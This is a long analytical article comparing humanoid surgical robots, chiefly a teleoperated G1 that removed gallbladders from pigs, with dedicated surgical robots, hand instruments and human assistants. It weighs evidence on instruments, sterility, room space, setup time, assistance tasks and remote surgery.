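The Dresden article gives inconsistent times, 83 and 109 seconds, for students using the straight instruments they had trained with. When they switched to ArtiSential, they took roughly four to five times as long, the tips of their instruments travelled about three times as far, and their workload score rose from 42 to 131. The San Diego seniors were likewise skilled with one kind of instrument and new to another, and they took about as long as those students did. The match is only rough, because the Dresden figures are medians, which a few very slow people hardly affect.

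More practice would have helped. In *Comparative study of proficiency improvement in ArtiSential* (Rho, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 18 surgeons used ArtiSential three times for a longer exercise, moving 44 pegs without passing them between hands. Those who had done fewer than 50 keyhole operations improved from 1,023 seconds to 484, and those who had done more than 100 improved from 273 to 189. The experienced surgeons therefore needed about 6 seconds per peg on their first attempt. By hand, the San Diego seniors took 38 seconds per transfer and the juniors 103. Passing an object between instruments takes extra time, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the San Diego surgeons did unusually badly by hand, even for people new to the instruments.

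Rho and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which five expert surgeons sewed with both ArtiSential and da Vinci, and found no statistically significant difference in total time. Five people are too few to show that the two are equally fast, but a gap as large as 450 seconds versus 78 would probably have shown up.

However, the Dresden students who trained with ArtiSential never caught up with those who used straight instruments. In *Laparoscopy training of novices with complex curved instruments using 2D- and 3D-visualization*, trained novices similarly needed 65 seconds with curved instruments and 50 with straight ones. Peg transfer doesn't require much bending of the tip, so a wrist may hinder more than it helps in that task. It might be more useful when a surgeon has to sew or cut at an awkward angle, although the Dresden students were also slower with ArtiSential in a sewing exercise.

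Using the same type of instrument by hand and on the humanoid shows what the robot adds, because only the way of controlling the tool changes. The result is encouraging. At the console, software takes care of the seesaw effect and the bending of the handle, and the surgeons in *LapSurgie* said that working this way took much less thought.

But the comparison does not show that a humanoid is better than ordinary keyhole surgery. Liang and colleagues describe "performance improvements of the humanoid platform over manual operation", which will mislead readers who don't notice that the manual tests did not use the straight instruments surgeons use every day. With straight instruments, average final-year trainees finish peg transfer in less than a third of the time the senior surgeons needed with the humanoid.

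This matters for the argument that humanoids could bring robotic surgery to hospitals that can't afford da Vinci. Surgeons in many of those hospitals already remove gallbladders with straight instruments, so a humanoid would have to improve on those. The team could test this by having the same surgeons repeat the exercise with their usual instruments. It could also train some of them with the humanoid and others with ArtiSential until their times stopped improving. Times with the humanoid would presumably fall too, since five minutes is very little practice for any of these methods.

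## Whether standard instruments and operating rooms were enough

One argument for humanoids is that they can use the instruments and rooms hospitals already have. The pig operations only partly support this. The table separates ordinary equipment and staff from what the San Diego team built, changed or brought in for the robot.

| | Ordinary equipment and staff | Built, changed or added for the humanoid |
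|---|---|---|
| Access to the abdomen | Ports, gas supply, the usual four-port layout for robotic surgery | Boards with printed markers for locating the ports |
| Picture | Keyhole camera | Headset |
| Instruments | ArtiSential hand instruments | Wrist mount, motor for the jaws, software model based on hand measurements |
| Clips | Hand-held clip applier | Nothing, because a person used it |
| Sterile barrier | Drapes over the animal | Gloves over the robot's arms |
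| Room | Operating room equipped for keyhole and robotic surgery | Console, computer, network, safety harness |
| People | Surgeon, bedside assistant, staff for anaesthesia and preparation | Engineers |

Nikita Thareja, a surgical trainee on the team, told UC San Diego that the humanoid "meshed with our workspace and workflow" surprisingly well. But the university's simulation center was a favourable place to try it because its rooms already had the infrastructure for robotic surgery. The operations didn't show how well the humanoid would work in a small or poorly equipped room, where it is supposed to have the biggest advantage.

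### The instruments

The robot held ArtiSential forceps, a commercial product made by LivsMed that American surgeons may use on patients. The summary attached to the FDA's clearance letter (2023) describes them as sterile, single-use instruments. Liang and colleagues criticise dedicated robots for tying hospitals to one manufacturer's disposable parts, but a humanoid with these forceps would also need a new set for every patient. The summary adds that LivsMed does not intend to market the forceps as part of a system, so the clearance would not automatically cover forceps sold with a robot.

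The summary also lists an 8 mm shaft for every version of the forceps, which is too wide for a 5 mm port. Liang and colleagues report three 5 mm ports and one 12 mm port, and the camera probably needed the 12 mm port. Either the paper gives the wrong port sizes or the robot held a slimmer instrument than those in the summary.

Whether ArtiSential counts as "standard" is debatable, since most keyhole surgeons use straight instruments. Liang and colleagues call the instruments "general-purpose" in the abstract but "specialized" and "robot-compatible" in their account of the pig operations. Afterwards, the surgeons and trainees suggested making the system compatible with standard laparoscopic instruments, so they evidently thought it wasn't yet compatible. A straight grasper would be easier for the software to model because it has no joint between handle and shaft, but the surgeon at the console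 would lose the wrist joint at the instrument's tip.

LivsMed supplied the instruments and supported their use in the animal experiments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Livesmed's Artisential Used in World's First Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026). The paper's acknowledgements don't mention this help. It is odd that the team still had to measure the instruments by hand even though their manufacturer was involved. The team blames these hand measurements for much of the robot's inaccuracy.

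Changing instruments was slow as well. An exchange typically took at least three minutes, whereas a surgeon working by hand pulls one instrument out and slides the next one in. The first operation had only two pauses of that length and the second had three, so the team can't have changed instruments often. A surgeon can remove a gallbladder with few changes, but an operation that alternates between cutting, sewing and stapling would be much harder with exchanges this slow.

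### The missing clip applier

A person closed the duct and artery in both pigs because the team had no clip applier that fitted the robot. Wristed clip appliers for human hands are already sold, and Jones and Szoka list one in the ArtiSential range in their overview for SAGES. The team therefore lacked an adapter to fit such a tool to the robot.

The robot's existing jaw motor moves a pair of finger rings through 45 degrees. A clip applier has to squeeze hard enough to close a metal or plastic clip, and someone has to reload it after each clip if it holds only one. The team would probably have had to design and test another mount for it, and then another for the next unusual instrument. A human hand needs no special mount, and neither would a humanoid whose fingers could work the instrument directly.

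This is evidence against the idea that a humanoid can use any instrument a surgeon uses. It matters less in a comparison with dedicated robots, because surgeons who use those often leave clipping to the bedside assistant too. *IDEAL–compliant implementation of the Dexter® surgical robot in cholecystectomy* (Dohmen, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 gallbladder removals in Bonn with Dexter, a two-armed robot from the Swiss company Distalmotion. A second surgeon at the table applied the clips, held the gallbladder and changed the instruments. Distalmotion presents this arrangement as an advantage because the surgeons can switch between robotic and ordinary keyhole surgery whenever they want.

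### Sterility

The team pulled sterile gloves over the G1's arms. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this would not be enough for a human patient. The robot would need proper drapes, and parts that touch the operating area would have to go through an autoclave, which kills germs with pressurised steam. Commercial humanoids have no parts that can be autoclaved.

Steam would ruin the motors and electronics of a dedicated robot too. Hospitals therefore cover the arms with sterile plastic and sterilise only the detachable instruments. On da Vinci, a coupling in the drape passes the motors' movement to the instrument. The method seems to work. *Evaluation of microbial occurrence in reusable robotic instruments for minimally invasive surgery*, a small pilot study, tested 20 instruments, including five clip appliers, after cleaning and sterilisation. Nothing grew from 19 of them. The other produced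 a single colony of bacteria, which the researchers attributed to contamination of the test.

A humanoid could copy this arrangement, so its whole body wouldn't have to withstand steam sterilization. The barrier is hard to place because ArtiSential forceps are sterile when unpacked, but the robot's unsterile mount and motor clamp directly onto the handle. The handle stays outside the patient, but the bedside assistant touches it when changing instruments and could carry germs to the ports. A sterile mount, with the motor behind the drape, would solve that. It would have to fit tightly, because any slack between the robot's hand and the instrument would shift the tip without the software detecting it.

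Drapes would also trap heat around the arms, and the G1 sometimes overheated even without a full drape. The camera in its head has to see the marker boards at the ports, so anything covering the head must be clear and free of glare. The boards would have to be sterile too, and a splash of blood or a fold of plastic could hide a marker. Liang and colleagues suggest transparent drapes but haven't tested whether the sensors and calibration work through them.

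Some evidence suggests that calibration can work with drapes on. *Localising under the drape* (2025) describes a method that uses bedside cameras to locate draped robot arms after the arms have moved into as few as six positions. But staff have to repeat the calibration whenever they rearrange the equipment, which would be a serious nuisance with a humanoid that needed repositioning as often as the G1 did. The researchers also haven't worked out how to keep the bedside cameras sterile.

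Large robots also make it harder to keep equipment sterile. Their arms can disturb the drapes when they collide with each other or with nearby equipment, according to *Optimal Multi-Manipulator Arm Placement for Maximal Dexterity during Robotics Surgery* (2021). Hospital staff interviewed for *Factors supporting and constraining the implementation of robot-assisted surgery* said that cramped rooms can lead people to accidentally contaminate equipment, which they then have to replace or drape again. A smaller robot might well reduce such accidents.

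Liang told DoNews that engineers can't solve the sterility problem alone, because medicine first has to set standards for robots that enter the sterile area. Draping robot arms is a starting point for a humanoid that stays at the table, but one that walks off to fetch supplies is more complicated. A surgeon who leaves the sterile area has to put on a fresh gown and gloves before coming back, and a humanoid would presumably need somebody to drape it again each time.

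### Space and weight

UC San Diego's comparison of a 60-pound humanoid with dedicated systems of about 1,800 pounds is misleading, because the lower figure covers only the robot. The operation also required the surgeon's console, a camera system and a gas supply. UC San Diego doesn't say which components the 1,800 pounds includes. A fair comparison would include the weight of all the equipment a hospital has to bring into the room.

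At the table, the humanoid takes up much less space. Liang and colleagues suggest that this could give the assistant more room to work and let the staff see one another better, though they didn't measure either. In the cadaver sinus operation, though, the surgeon told Cho and colleagues that the G1 held the camera in the middle of the narrow passage, where the instruments needed to move. A human assistant would keep it at the edge. Cho and colleagues think a different mount or approach angle might fix much of this.

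Liang and colleagues claim that dedicated robots need more space than older operating rooms provide, citing *Room Size Influences Flow in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Kanji, Cohen and colleagues, 2021). Kanji's team watched 56 da Vinci operations at two American hospitals, in rooms of 386 to 691 square feet (36 to 64 square metres). They counted every interruption caused by the surroundings, such as a tangled cable or a bin in the wrong place.

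While staff were preparing the room, larger rooms had more interruptions, with 1.7 more an hour for each additional 100 square feet. Kanji and colleagues think people had farther to walk in the larger rooms and filled them with more equipment. The pattern reversed while staff were bringing the robot to the patient, when each additional 100 square feet went with 1.7 fewer interruptions an hour. They found no clear effect of room size once the surgeon was at the console, or over the operation as a whole.

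This supports humanoids less than it first appears to. Surgeons performed da Vinci operations in a 386-square-foot room, although Kanji and colleagues don't say whether the hospital had altered it. The two hospitals also differed by 4.9 to 7.5 interruptions an hour, about the predicted difference between the study's largest and smallest rooms. Cables caused nearly a fifth of the interruptions at both hospitals. A humanoid would make it easier to clear a path to the table, but its console and camera system have cables too.

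### Setting up

Docking a dedicated robot, which means connecting it to the ports, takes an average of 4 to 29 minutes depending on the study, according to Mintz, Elazary and colleagues (2024) in *A simple technique to improve docking time in robotic surgery*. Much of the variation comes from how researchers define docking time. Some start timing at the first cut and others when the robot starts moving, and the shortest times usually leave out inserting the instruments.

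Experience makes setup much faster. Between their first ten operations with Dexter and their next ten, Dohmen and colleagues cut docking time from 11.4 to 7.1 minutes, draping time from 14.0 to 11.6 minutes, and the nurses' preparation time from 63 to 51 minutes. *Feasibility and early safety outcomes of robotic-assisted bariatric surgery* reports that docking time with Versius, a British robot with each arm on its own cart, fell from 17 to 7 minutes over 200 weight-loss operations. Da Vinci can be quicker still. *Medtronic's Hugo™ robotic surgery system for robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* cites a comparison in which docking took 3 minutes with da Vinci and 8 with Hugo, another robot with separate carts.

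Liang and colleagues don't report how long the humanoid's initial setup took, but they write that redeploying it typically took at least three minutes. Moving it once could therefore take as long as docking da Vinci did in that comparison. A dedicated robot usually stays docked until the operation is over. Unless a humanoid can also stay in place, being easy to wheel or walk to the table won't save much time.

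Mintz and colleagues used an ordinary hand instrument to shorten docking. A robot's arm gives no feeling of resistance, so staff normally have to turn the camera towards each port and watch the instrument go in. The surgeons instead pushed a hand-held grasper through the port first, felt whether anything was in the way, and used the grasper to aim the robot's arm. Docking Hugo this way took 4.3 minutes instead of 7.8, but they tried it in only ten operations, six of them simple hernia repairs with three arms.

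UC San Diego also says that dedicated robots need large teams to set them up. In *The use of laser-assisted cart positioning significantly reduces the docking time*, three people docked Hugo. A nurse moved the four carts, and two surgeons placed the arms and instruments. The San Diego paper gives no headcount for the pig operations, but surgeons and engineers worked closely together to set up the humanoid. A new dedicated robot can also be labour-intensive. In Bonn, 30 nurses and six surgeons trained on Dexter, and a specialist from the manufacturer attended every operation. But hospitals have shown they can run dedicated robots without the people who invented them.

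### Human shape or small size

The pig operations required very little of the G1's human shape. It stood in a harness, so it made little use of its legs, and a mount replaced the grip of its fingers. The surgeon needed its two light arms, and the software relied on the camera in its head. Cho and colleagues went further, strapping their G1 to a chair and fixing the camera to its wrist with a 3D-printed adapter.

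Such arms don't have to belong to a humanoid. The San Diego software requires the port's location and a model of how the instrument bends, and any arm with enough joints, reach and strength could make the movements it calculates. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, used an ordinary industrial arm in live pigs. The San Diego team added the mount and the model of the hand instrument, and both could be used with an industrial arm.

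*DASH* (2026) presents an adapter for attaching da Vinci instruments to humanoids and to serial-link arms, the factory-style arms whose joints are connected one after another. With da Vinci instruments, a humanoid would no longer need to imitate a surgeon's grip and would have a wider choice of tools, including clip appliers. However, it would lose the advantage of using instruments the hospital already stocks. Because the same adapter works on both kinds of robot, it further suggests that a surgical robot doesn't need a human-like body.

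A human body could matter more if the robot did things the G1 did not do in the pig surgeries, such as walking to the table by itself, switching instruments, or handing the surgeon a swab. For that it would need fingers good enough to replace the mount. The simplest way to measure how much the human shape helps today would be to put the same instruments and mounts on two industrial arms on a cart, and have the same surgeons use both that robot and the G1.

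### Smaller dedicated robots

A dedicated robot can now be a set of separate units instead of one large machine with four arms. Versius has a console, three instrument units and a camera unit, according to *Usability of an independent arm modular robotic system in abdominal wall surgery*, and staff can bring in only the units they need. In its first trial in patients, surgeons also used four ports to remove gallbladders: one for the camera, two 5 mm ports for the robot and one for the assistant, as *Interim safety analysis of the first-in-human clinical trial* describes. The whole team had trained for three and a half days.

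Versius can work in small bodies too. *Is There a Place for Versius (CMR) Robotic Platform in Children?* reports 14 operations on children, some as light as 15 kg, with no conversions and no complications during surgery. Removing a gallbladder took a median of 85 minutes. But the separate carts aren't always quick to arrange. Docking took a median of 17 minutes, and 45 minutes in one case.

One study allows a rough comparison with the humanoid step by step. In *Primarily Gasless Robot-Assisted Cholecystectomy in Dogs*, surgeons used Versius to remove gallbladders from dog cadavers:

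| | Versius, dog cadavers | Humanoid, case 1 | Humanoid, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissection around the duct and artery | 10–15 min | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| Clipping | 3–5 min | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Peeling the gallbladder off the liver | 12–18 min | 31:58 | 23:08 |

The Versius figures are approximate, and the dissection time includes exposing the area. Cadavers also don't bleed or breathe, which makes them easier to operate on. Even so, the humanoid kept up in dissection and clipping, though people did the clipping by hand. It was clearly slower at peeling off the gallbladder. The instruments have to work along the organ's whole length in that step, so short arms are likely to be a handicap.

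Dexter is probably the closest dedicated equivalent to what the San Diego team built. It has two arms and leaves room for an assistant who clips by hand. Surgeons in Bonn spent an average of 44 to 49 minutes at its console, which falls between the humanoid's times of 32 and 56 minutes, but they were operating on people rather than pigs. None of their 20 operations needed conversion, though one patient needed a second operation for bleeding that the surgeons did not attribute to the robot. The cases were fairly easy because the surgeons had excluded emergencies, severe inflammation and patients with morbid obesity.

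LivsMed, which makes the humanoid's instruments, is also developing a dedicated surgical robot called Stark. The company unveiled it in May 2026 and hopes to have it approved in South Korea by the end of the year, Asia Business Daily reports.

Miniature robots save the most space. MIRA, from the American company Virtual Incision, weighs about 2 pounds and enters the abdomen through a single cut. The FDA authorised it in 2024 for removing part of the colon. It is far easier to carry than a G1, but it also needs a console. Its instruments are built in, so it can't use the ones a hospital already owns.

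Surgeons who mainly want a wristed instrument may not need a robot at the table. Powered hand-held instruments, such as HandX from the Israeli company Human Xtensions, use small motors to bend the tip while the surgeon holds the handle and keeps the shaft pivoting at the port by feel. They need no docking and hardly any floor space. But the surgeon has to stand beside the patient, so these instruments don't help a village that has no surgeon.

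## Humanoids as assistants to a surgeon

Most people who want humanoids to operate would have them start by holding the camera, pulling tissue aside and passing instruments, because these jobs look easier. Humanoids can already hold a camera steady. But an assistant also has to press gently and anticipate what the surgeon will want next, and humanoids are much worse at both.

### Holding the camera

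In a cadaver operation at Johns Hopkins University, Cho and colleagues had a teleoperated G1 hold the camera, a standard rigid endoscope. The operation was a sphenoidectomy, which is surgery on the sphenoid sinus, an air-filled space deep behind the nose. The surgeon had more than 15 years' experience of sinus surgery. The robot had to bring the endoscope to the sinus, keep the picture steady while the surgeon removed tissue, and then move to show what lay behind. The team interviewed the surgeon for about half an hour afterwards.

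The surgeon finished the operation, and the picture didn't drift or shake. The surgeon said the robot did "better than what I expected" but was "nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant.

The most serious fault was that the endoscope pushed hard against the surrounding tissue, which would have put a live patient at risk. The surgeon could tell from distortions in the picture, but the person steering the endoscope couldn't feel the pressure. Cho and colleagues didn't measure the force, and they don't know whether the robot, the controls or the operator's inexperience caused the problem.

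The endoscope also got in the way of the surgeon's instruments. Cho and colleagues suspect that a better mount or angle won't fully fix this, because a humanoid can't move around a surgeon's hands as freely as a person can.

The surgeon's most important requirement was "an elegant way to abort the operation". The robot should warn the team before it fails and then withdraw from the patient in a controlled way. Cutting the power would leave a rigid tube deep in the patient's nose. This robot sat in a chair, but a humanoid standing on its own legs might also fall over.

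Before the operation, the surgeon and the operator had to practise together and agree on how to give directions, because doctors give them relative to the patient. During the surgery, the operator followed the procedure and decided when to move the robot. The experiment therefore tested the robot's body but not its ability to assist on its own, and it did not compare the robot with a human assistant or another robot.

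Liang and colleagues add a little evidence from a live animal. Their second humanoid briefly steered the camera in the first pig operation, but a G1 used this way is only doing the job of a robotic camera holder.

### Dedicated assistants

Maestro, from the French company Moon Surgical, is probably the humanoid's closest rival as an assistant. Its two cart-mounted arms hold an ordinary keyhole camera and grasper while the surgeon stands at the table and operates by hand. American regulators cleared an early version in 2022, according to the SAGES review *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*. The first ten patients all had their gallbladders removed without significant complications from the device, as Cadière, Himpens and colleagues (2023) reported in *First human surgery using a surgical assistance robotics device for laparoscopic cholecystectomies*.

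*Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Azagury, Mercoli and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 gallbladder removals using Maestro with the 79 that the same two surgeons had done just before their French hospital introduced it. Operations averaged 29 minutes in both groups. Times varied less with Maestro, with a standard deviation of 10.1 minutes instead of 15.5, which would make it easier to plan a day's operations.

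Azagury and colleagues credit the steadier camera and retraction. That is plausible, but the hospital didn't assign patients at random, and nobody graded how difficult each operation was. The earlier group's patients were also somewhat heavier, and several very long operations caused much of the variation in that group. The statistical test assumes that times follow a bell curve, but a bell curve with the earlier group's average and spread would give about 3% of operations a negative duration. The real times must therefore have been lopsided, which makes the result less certain than it looks.

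Even if Maestro made no difference to the variation, the study is far better evidence of safety than a test on one cadaver. The device caused no complications in 79 patients, and the surgeons never had to stop using it.

Most camera holders need the surgeon to steer them, which adds to the workload, as Bucher, Bruewer and colleagues point out in *Comparison of a surgeon-controlled robotic camera holder with conventional assistants*. In a randomised trial of another holder, AutoLap, the assistant no longer had to stand twisted with one hand still, but the surgeon's posture didn't improve (*Ergonomics in handheld and robot-assisted camera control*). Maestro has optional software that follows the instruments and moves the camera automatically. A humanoid would need similar software or a person to steer it.

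Holding the camera is tiring enough to make an assistant's hand shake, but it helps junior surgeons learn keyhole surgery, according to *Physical and mental health impairments experienced by operating surgeons and camera-holder assistants*. They would lose that practice if a humanoid or a camera-holding device did the job instead.

### Work that depends on touch

A humanoid could be worth using if it did jobs that a camera holder can't, but many of those jobs would require it to use its hands. In the pig operations, a mount did the gripping, but a year earlier the San Diego group had the robot try holding medical tools with its fingers. *Humanoids in Hospitals* (Atar, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes seven tasks that people without clinical training performed on mannequins and practice models by teleoperating a G1.

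| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Listening to the heart with a stethoscope | About 6 seconds to reach each position, but the robot's vibrations masked some of the sound |
| Feeling a baby's position through the mother's abdomen | Completed the movements, but the hands sensed pressure poorly |
| Pumping air into the lungs with a bag and mask | 87% of breaths had the right volume, or 93% when a person held the mask |
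| Putting a breathing tube down the throat | Placed the tube after a person helped to lift the airway open |
| Cutting an opening in the windpipe | Of 10 cuts, 3 succeeded, 4 were too short and 3 damaged other tissue |
| Ultrasound-guided injection | 14 of 20 reached the blood vessel, 5 of them after a correction |
| Passing a suture needle through a pad | 7 of 16 succeeded |

The robot did best at squeezing the bag, a repetitive movement that engineers can program directly. Three people who tried the same task got the volume right in 53%, 80% and 93% of breaths, and all three pumped slightly too fast. The injections also went fairly well for operators with no medical training. In separate studies, untrained medical students succeeded 36% of the time and experienced anaesthetists 90%.

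Lifting the airway open takes about 44 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 4.5 kg, which is more than the G1's arm can manage. A bigger humanoid could be strong enough, but extra strength would not have prevented most of the failed stitches. Half of the attempts failed as the needle went in, mainly because it turned inside the pad, where the operator could no longer see it well. Atar and colleagues conclude that precise needle work needs a sense of touch. A specialised suturing system in an earlier study succeeded in 86% of its attempts.

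A task can therefore be hard for a robot even if it counts as assistance. A humanoid that can't feel tissue would have trouble keeping the right tension on a gallbladder for the same reason it had trouble with the needle.

### Passing instruments

Handing over instruments doesn't involve touching the patient's organs, but it requires anticipating what the surgeon will need. An experienced scrub nurse often has the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks. Robots pass instruments more slowly than people do, so they need more advance notice.

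*Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments* (Wagner, Jourdan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that did a scrub nurse's job beside the operating table in Munich. Its software uses video from inside the abdomen to predict which instrument the surgeon will need next. To count as correct, a prediction had to come no more than six seconds before or one second after the current instrument left the picture. The team trained the model on 34 recorded gallbladder removals and tested it on eight others, which averaged 24 instrument changes each.

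The software predicted about 70% of the changes, or roughly 17 in a typical operation, and about 77% of its predictions were right. The 71.54% that Wagner and colleagues report as the share of instruments anticipated is actually an F1 score, which combines those two measures.

The software was very good at routine instrument changes, with an F1 score of 96% for the grasper in the surgeon's left-hand port. The score was 34% for the scissors, because surgeons differ in how many clips they apply before cutting. It was only 17% for the irrigator in the right-hand port, which the surgeon needs there when something bleeds or smoke blocks the view. The irrigator was needed there only three times in the eight test operations, so the software had few chances to get it right. But a delay caused by the wrong instrument matters most when the surgeon is dealing with bleeding.

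A humanoid could run the same software as an arm fixed beside the table, so its human shape doesn't help it predict what the surgeon wants. The shape might help when an instrument isn't on the tray, since the fixed arm can't go and get it.

In *RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou et al., 2026), a G1 fetched and handed over supplies in simulated operations. The software keeps its predictions about the surgeon separate from what it has confirmed. If it predicts that the surgeon will soon need gauze, the robot can get some ready, but it hands the gauze over only once the surgeon says, or the cameras show, that the previous step is complete. When a request changes, the software keeps the part of the plan that still works and rewrites the rest. The robot completed multi-stage tasks and adapted to changed requests.

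Jia and colleagues also limit how the robot moves near people. It slows down as it approaches the surgeon's working area and stops at the edge. During a handover, it backs away if someone moves unexpectedly. If a separate program detects abnormal forces, joints moving too fast or persistent shaking, it stops the robot until a person allows it to continue. Stopping is sensible for a robot carrying gauze, but the surgeon in the cadaver study wanted a robot that can get its instrument out of the patient when something goes wrong, which is harder.

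### Starting away from the patient

One way to avoid these dangers is to begin with jobs outside the sterile area. Kernbach, Brat, Topol and colleagues propose this in a perspective article in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, as reported in Humanoid.guide's *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles*. They would introduce humanoids in stages:

1. Engineers test the robot in laboratories and simulations. They check basic skills such as recognising, gripping and handing over objects separately from its ability to follow instructions and finish a task under supervision.
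2. The robot does low-risk work under close supervision, such as stocking supplies, managing equipment, cleaning, and preparing rooms between operations.
3. After further validation, it takes over selected tasks from circulating nurses, who fetch supplies and run equipment outside the sterile area, and from scrub nurses.

The early plan excludes high-risk surgical work. A humanoid would have to cope with loss of balance, hardware faults, electrical interference, spilled fluids and unreliable connections. Hospitals would need rules for the video it records, and patients would have to know what the robot will do, and how independently, before they consent. According to Humanoid.guide's account of the article, a wheeled or single-purpose robot may be safer and cheaper for well-defined jobs, and it remains an open question whether operating rooms need a human-shaped robot at all.

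These stages are ordered by how much harm a mistake could do, which is a good reason to follow them. Later stages are not necessarily harder, because a surgeon can supply the judgement for a robot that operates, while a robot that restocks shelves saves staff time only if it works by itself.

In *ActOR*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of independence at Johns Hopkins. They put a G1 in a mock operating room with nobody else taking part and told it to find a bottle and drop it in the biohazard bin. A camera on the wall and another in the robot's head located the objects, and a large language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose each action from ready-made skills such as walking to an object or picking it up.

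The robot cleared up the bottle in 14 of 20 attempts. In five of the failures, the vision software missed the bottle or mistook it for something else, and in the sixth the robot failed twice to grip it. The researchers had made the task easier by placing everything within the robot's reach. It could handle only fairly large objects and couldn't open cabinets or push carts.

Much of the robot's success came from retrying after failures. In a simulation of three similar tasks, it succeeded 83% of the time when the language model could respond to failures, and 47% when the first failure ended the attempt. When the researchers deliberately moved objects or disturbed the robot's movements, the rates fell to 52% and 8%.

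*SurgeCount* (2026) describes a similar result with a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges, a task staff do to make sure none is left inside the patient. The robot gripped a sponge's thread on 54% of attempts when the thread was visible and on 33% when it had to uncover the thread first. It still completed 12 of 20 counts, with an average of 4.3 retries each.

The methods that make unreliable robots useful for clearing up a room will be much less useful for holding tissue. A robot can drop a bottle or a used sponge several times without hurting anyone, but each failed grip on a gallbladder may tear tissue.

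Legs have both advantages and drawbacks for this work too. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the robot's overheating and inaccuracy to the effort of balancing. They think wheels would make it steadier, though worse at getting through narrow gaps and over cables on the floor. A hospital with flat floors and tidy cables might not need a robot that walks. *ORB* (2025) describes tests of a wheeled robot, Fetch, on fetching items from a shelf and restocking bins for operating rooms.

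### Trials in real hospitals

A hospital in Milan has been trying a 1.2-metre robot called Alter-Ego since April 2026 on a ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses them. It can stand in for a doctor who is working remotely, bring a bottle of water or guide a patient to treatment, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). Patients can also enter their pain level on a screen on its chest, and the answer is sent to the nurses.

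An operator controlled the robot remotely at first, and the team planned to let it work autonomously from July, according to InternetUA's *В італійській лікарні тестують 1,2-метрового робота для допомоги пацієнтам* (2026). The head of the unit had worried that patients would react badly but was soon very pleased. A neurologist there said nobody had considered letting the robot give patients their pills.

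Plans to use humanoids in surgical care are at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the American hospital group AdventHealth and the company PeritasAI agreed to explore how humanoids could help before, during and after operations (Paone, *The humanoid robots are coming … to the perioperative suite?*, 2026). A month later PeritasAI announced a partnership with Lightwheel that aims to put humanoids into working clinical settings (HospiMedica, *New Partnership Advances Physical AI into Perioperative Workflows*, 2026). Neither announcement includes results.

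Hospitals have used simpler delivery robots for years, and these have not always relieved the staff, which is a reason to measure whether a humanoid does. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites a seven-month study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot and a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. It also cites a study of a robot that one hospital unit welcomed and another resented, depending on how busy the staff were and how often the robot interrupted them.

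## Remote and autonomous surgery with either kind of robot

Supporters hope that humanoids could bring surgery to places without a surgeon. Shanglei Liu gave the examples of a ship and a village. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) list disaster zones, military settings and space missions in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, but they were writing about remote surgery in general and used a dedicated robot.

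The pig operations did not test long-distance surgery. The console and the robot were in the same surgical centre, and Liang and colleagues report no trial over a longer distance. Surgeons have used dedicated robots to operate on patients in other cities for 25 years.

### Who still has to be there

A remote link takes only the console surgeon out of the operating room. The pig operations also relied on a veterinarian for the anaesthetic, people to place the ports, a bedside assistant and engineers. A person also did the clipping, one of the few steps in the operation that are hard to undo, so in a village someone at the table would have to do it.

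The Clinical Robotic Surgery Association held a conference in November 2025 to agree on rules for remote operations. Fong, Raptis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, list what the patient's hospital should have:

- a qualified practitioner at the bedside, a scrub nurse or technician, a circulating nurse, and someone to give the anaesthetic
- a local surgeon who can perform the operation or at least control bleeding
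- instruments for open surgery, a supply of blood suited to the risk, and, in a small hospital, a plan for moving the patient to a larger one
- staff who have rehearsed a lost connection, sudden bleeding and removing the robot in an emergency

Several authors work for companies that sell surgical robots or remote-surgery services, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people an operation needs.

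The local surgeon should be in the room during the critical parts of high-risk operations, but need only be in the building for others. Fong and colleagues discuss gallbladder removal as a low-risk example, but they define high risk as a more than 1.5% chance of major bleeding that requires a transfusion. One database in their table, covering about 234,000 robotic gallbladder removals, has a transfusion rate of 2%, so the local surgeon may have to stand by in the room for this operation too.

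This weakens the village argument a good deal. A village with a surgeon who can finish a gallbladder removal by hand has little need for a remote surgeon. Remote surgery makes more sense for a town hospital whose general surgeon can stop bleeding but doesn't do specialised cancer operations. On a ship far from port, less back-up might be reasonable if the patient would otherwise die. But a failed operation with nobody there to rescue the patient could be worse than treating the symptoms and waiting for evacuation.

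### Remote operations on patients

The first transatlantic operation, in 2001, was also a gallbladder removal. A surgeon in New York operated on a patient in Strasbourg with a round-trip delay of about 155 ms, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. The connection was too expensive for the method to spread. Canadian surgeons then ran a more regular service over 400 km, and their first 21 operations had no serious complications during surgery and no conversions to open surgery.

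Fong and colleagues count more than 500 remote robotic operations on people so far. The strongest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who randomly assigned 72 patients with prostate cancer or kidney tumours to remote or local robotic surgery. Brucchi, Stanco and colleagues (2026) review two other Chinese trials in *Early clinical experience with the Toumai robotic system in general surgery*. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* describes a surgeon in Asia operating on patients in Kuwait, and *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports five remote operations in Brazil. The first remote operation between two American hospitals took place on 25 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026).

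| Operation | Remote patients | Distance | Average delay | Result | Back-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate or kidney, China (Wang and colleagues) | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms | All completed remotely | Local surgeon and second console |
| Gallbladder, China (Brucchi and colleagues) | 20 | 70 km | 43 ms | 19 completed, 1 converted | Bedside team and second console |
| Stomach cancer, China (Brucchi and colleagues) | 27 | 15 km | 32 ms (226 ms with equipment) | All completed remotely | Bedside surgeon and second console |
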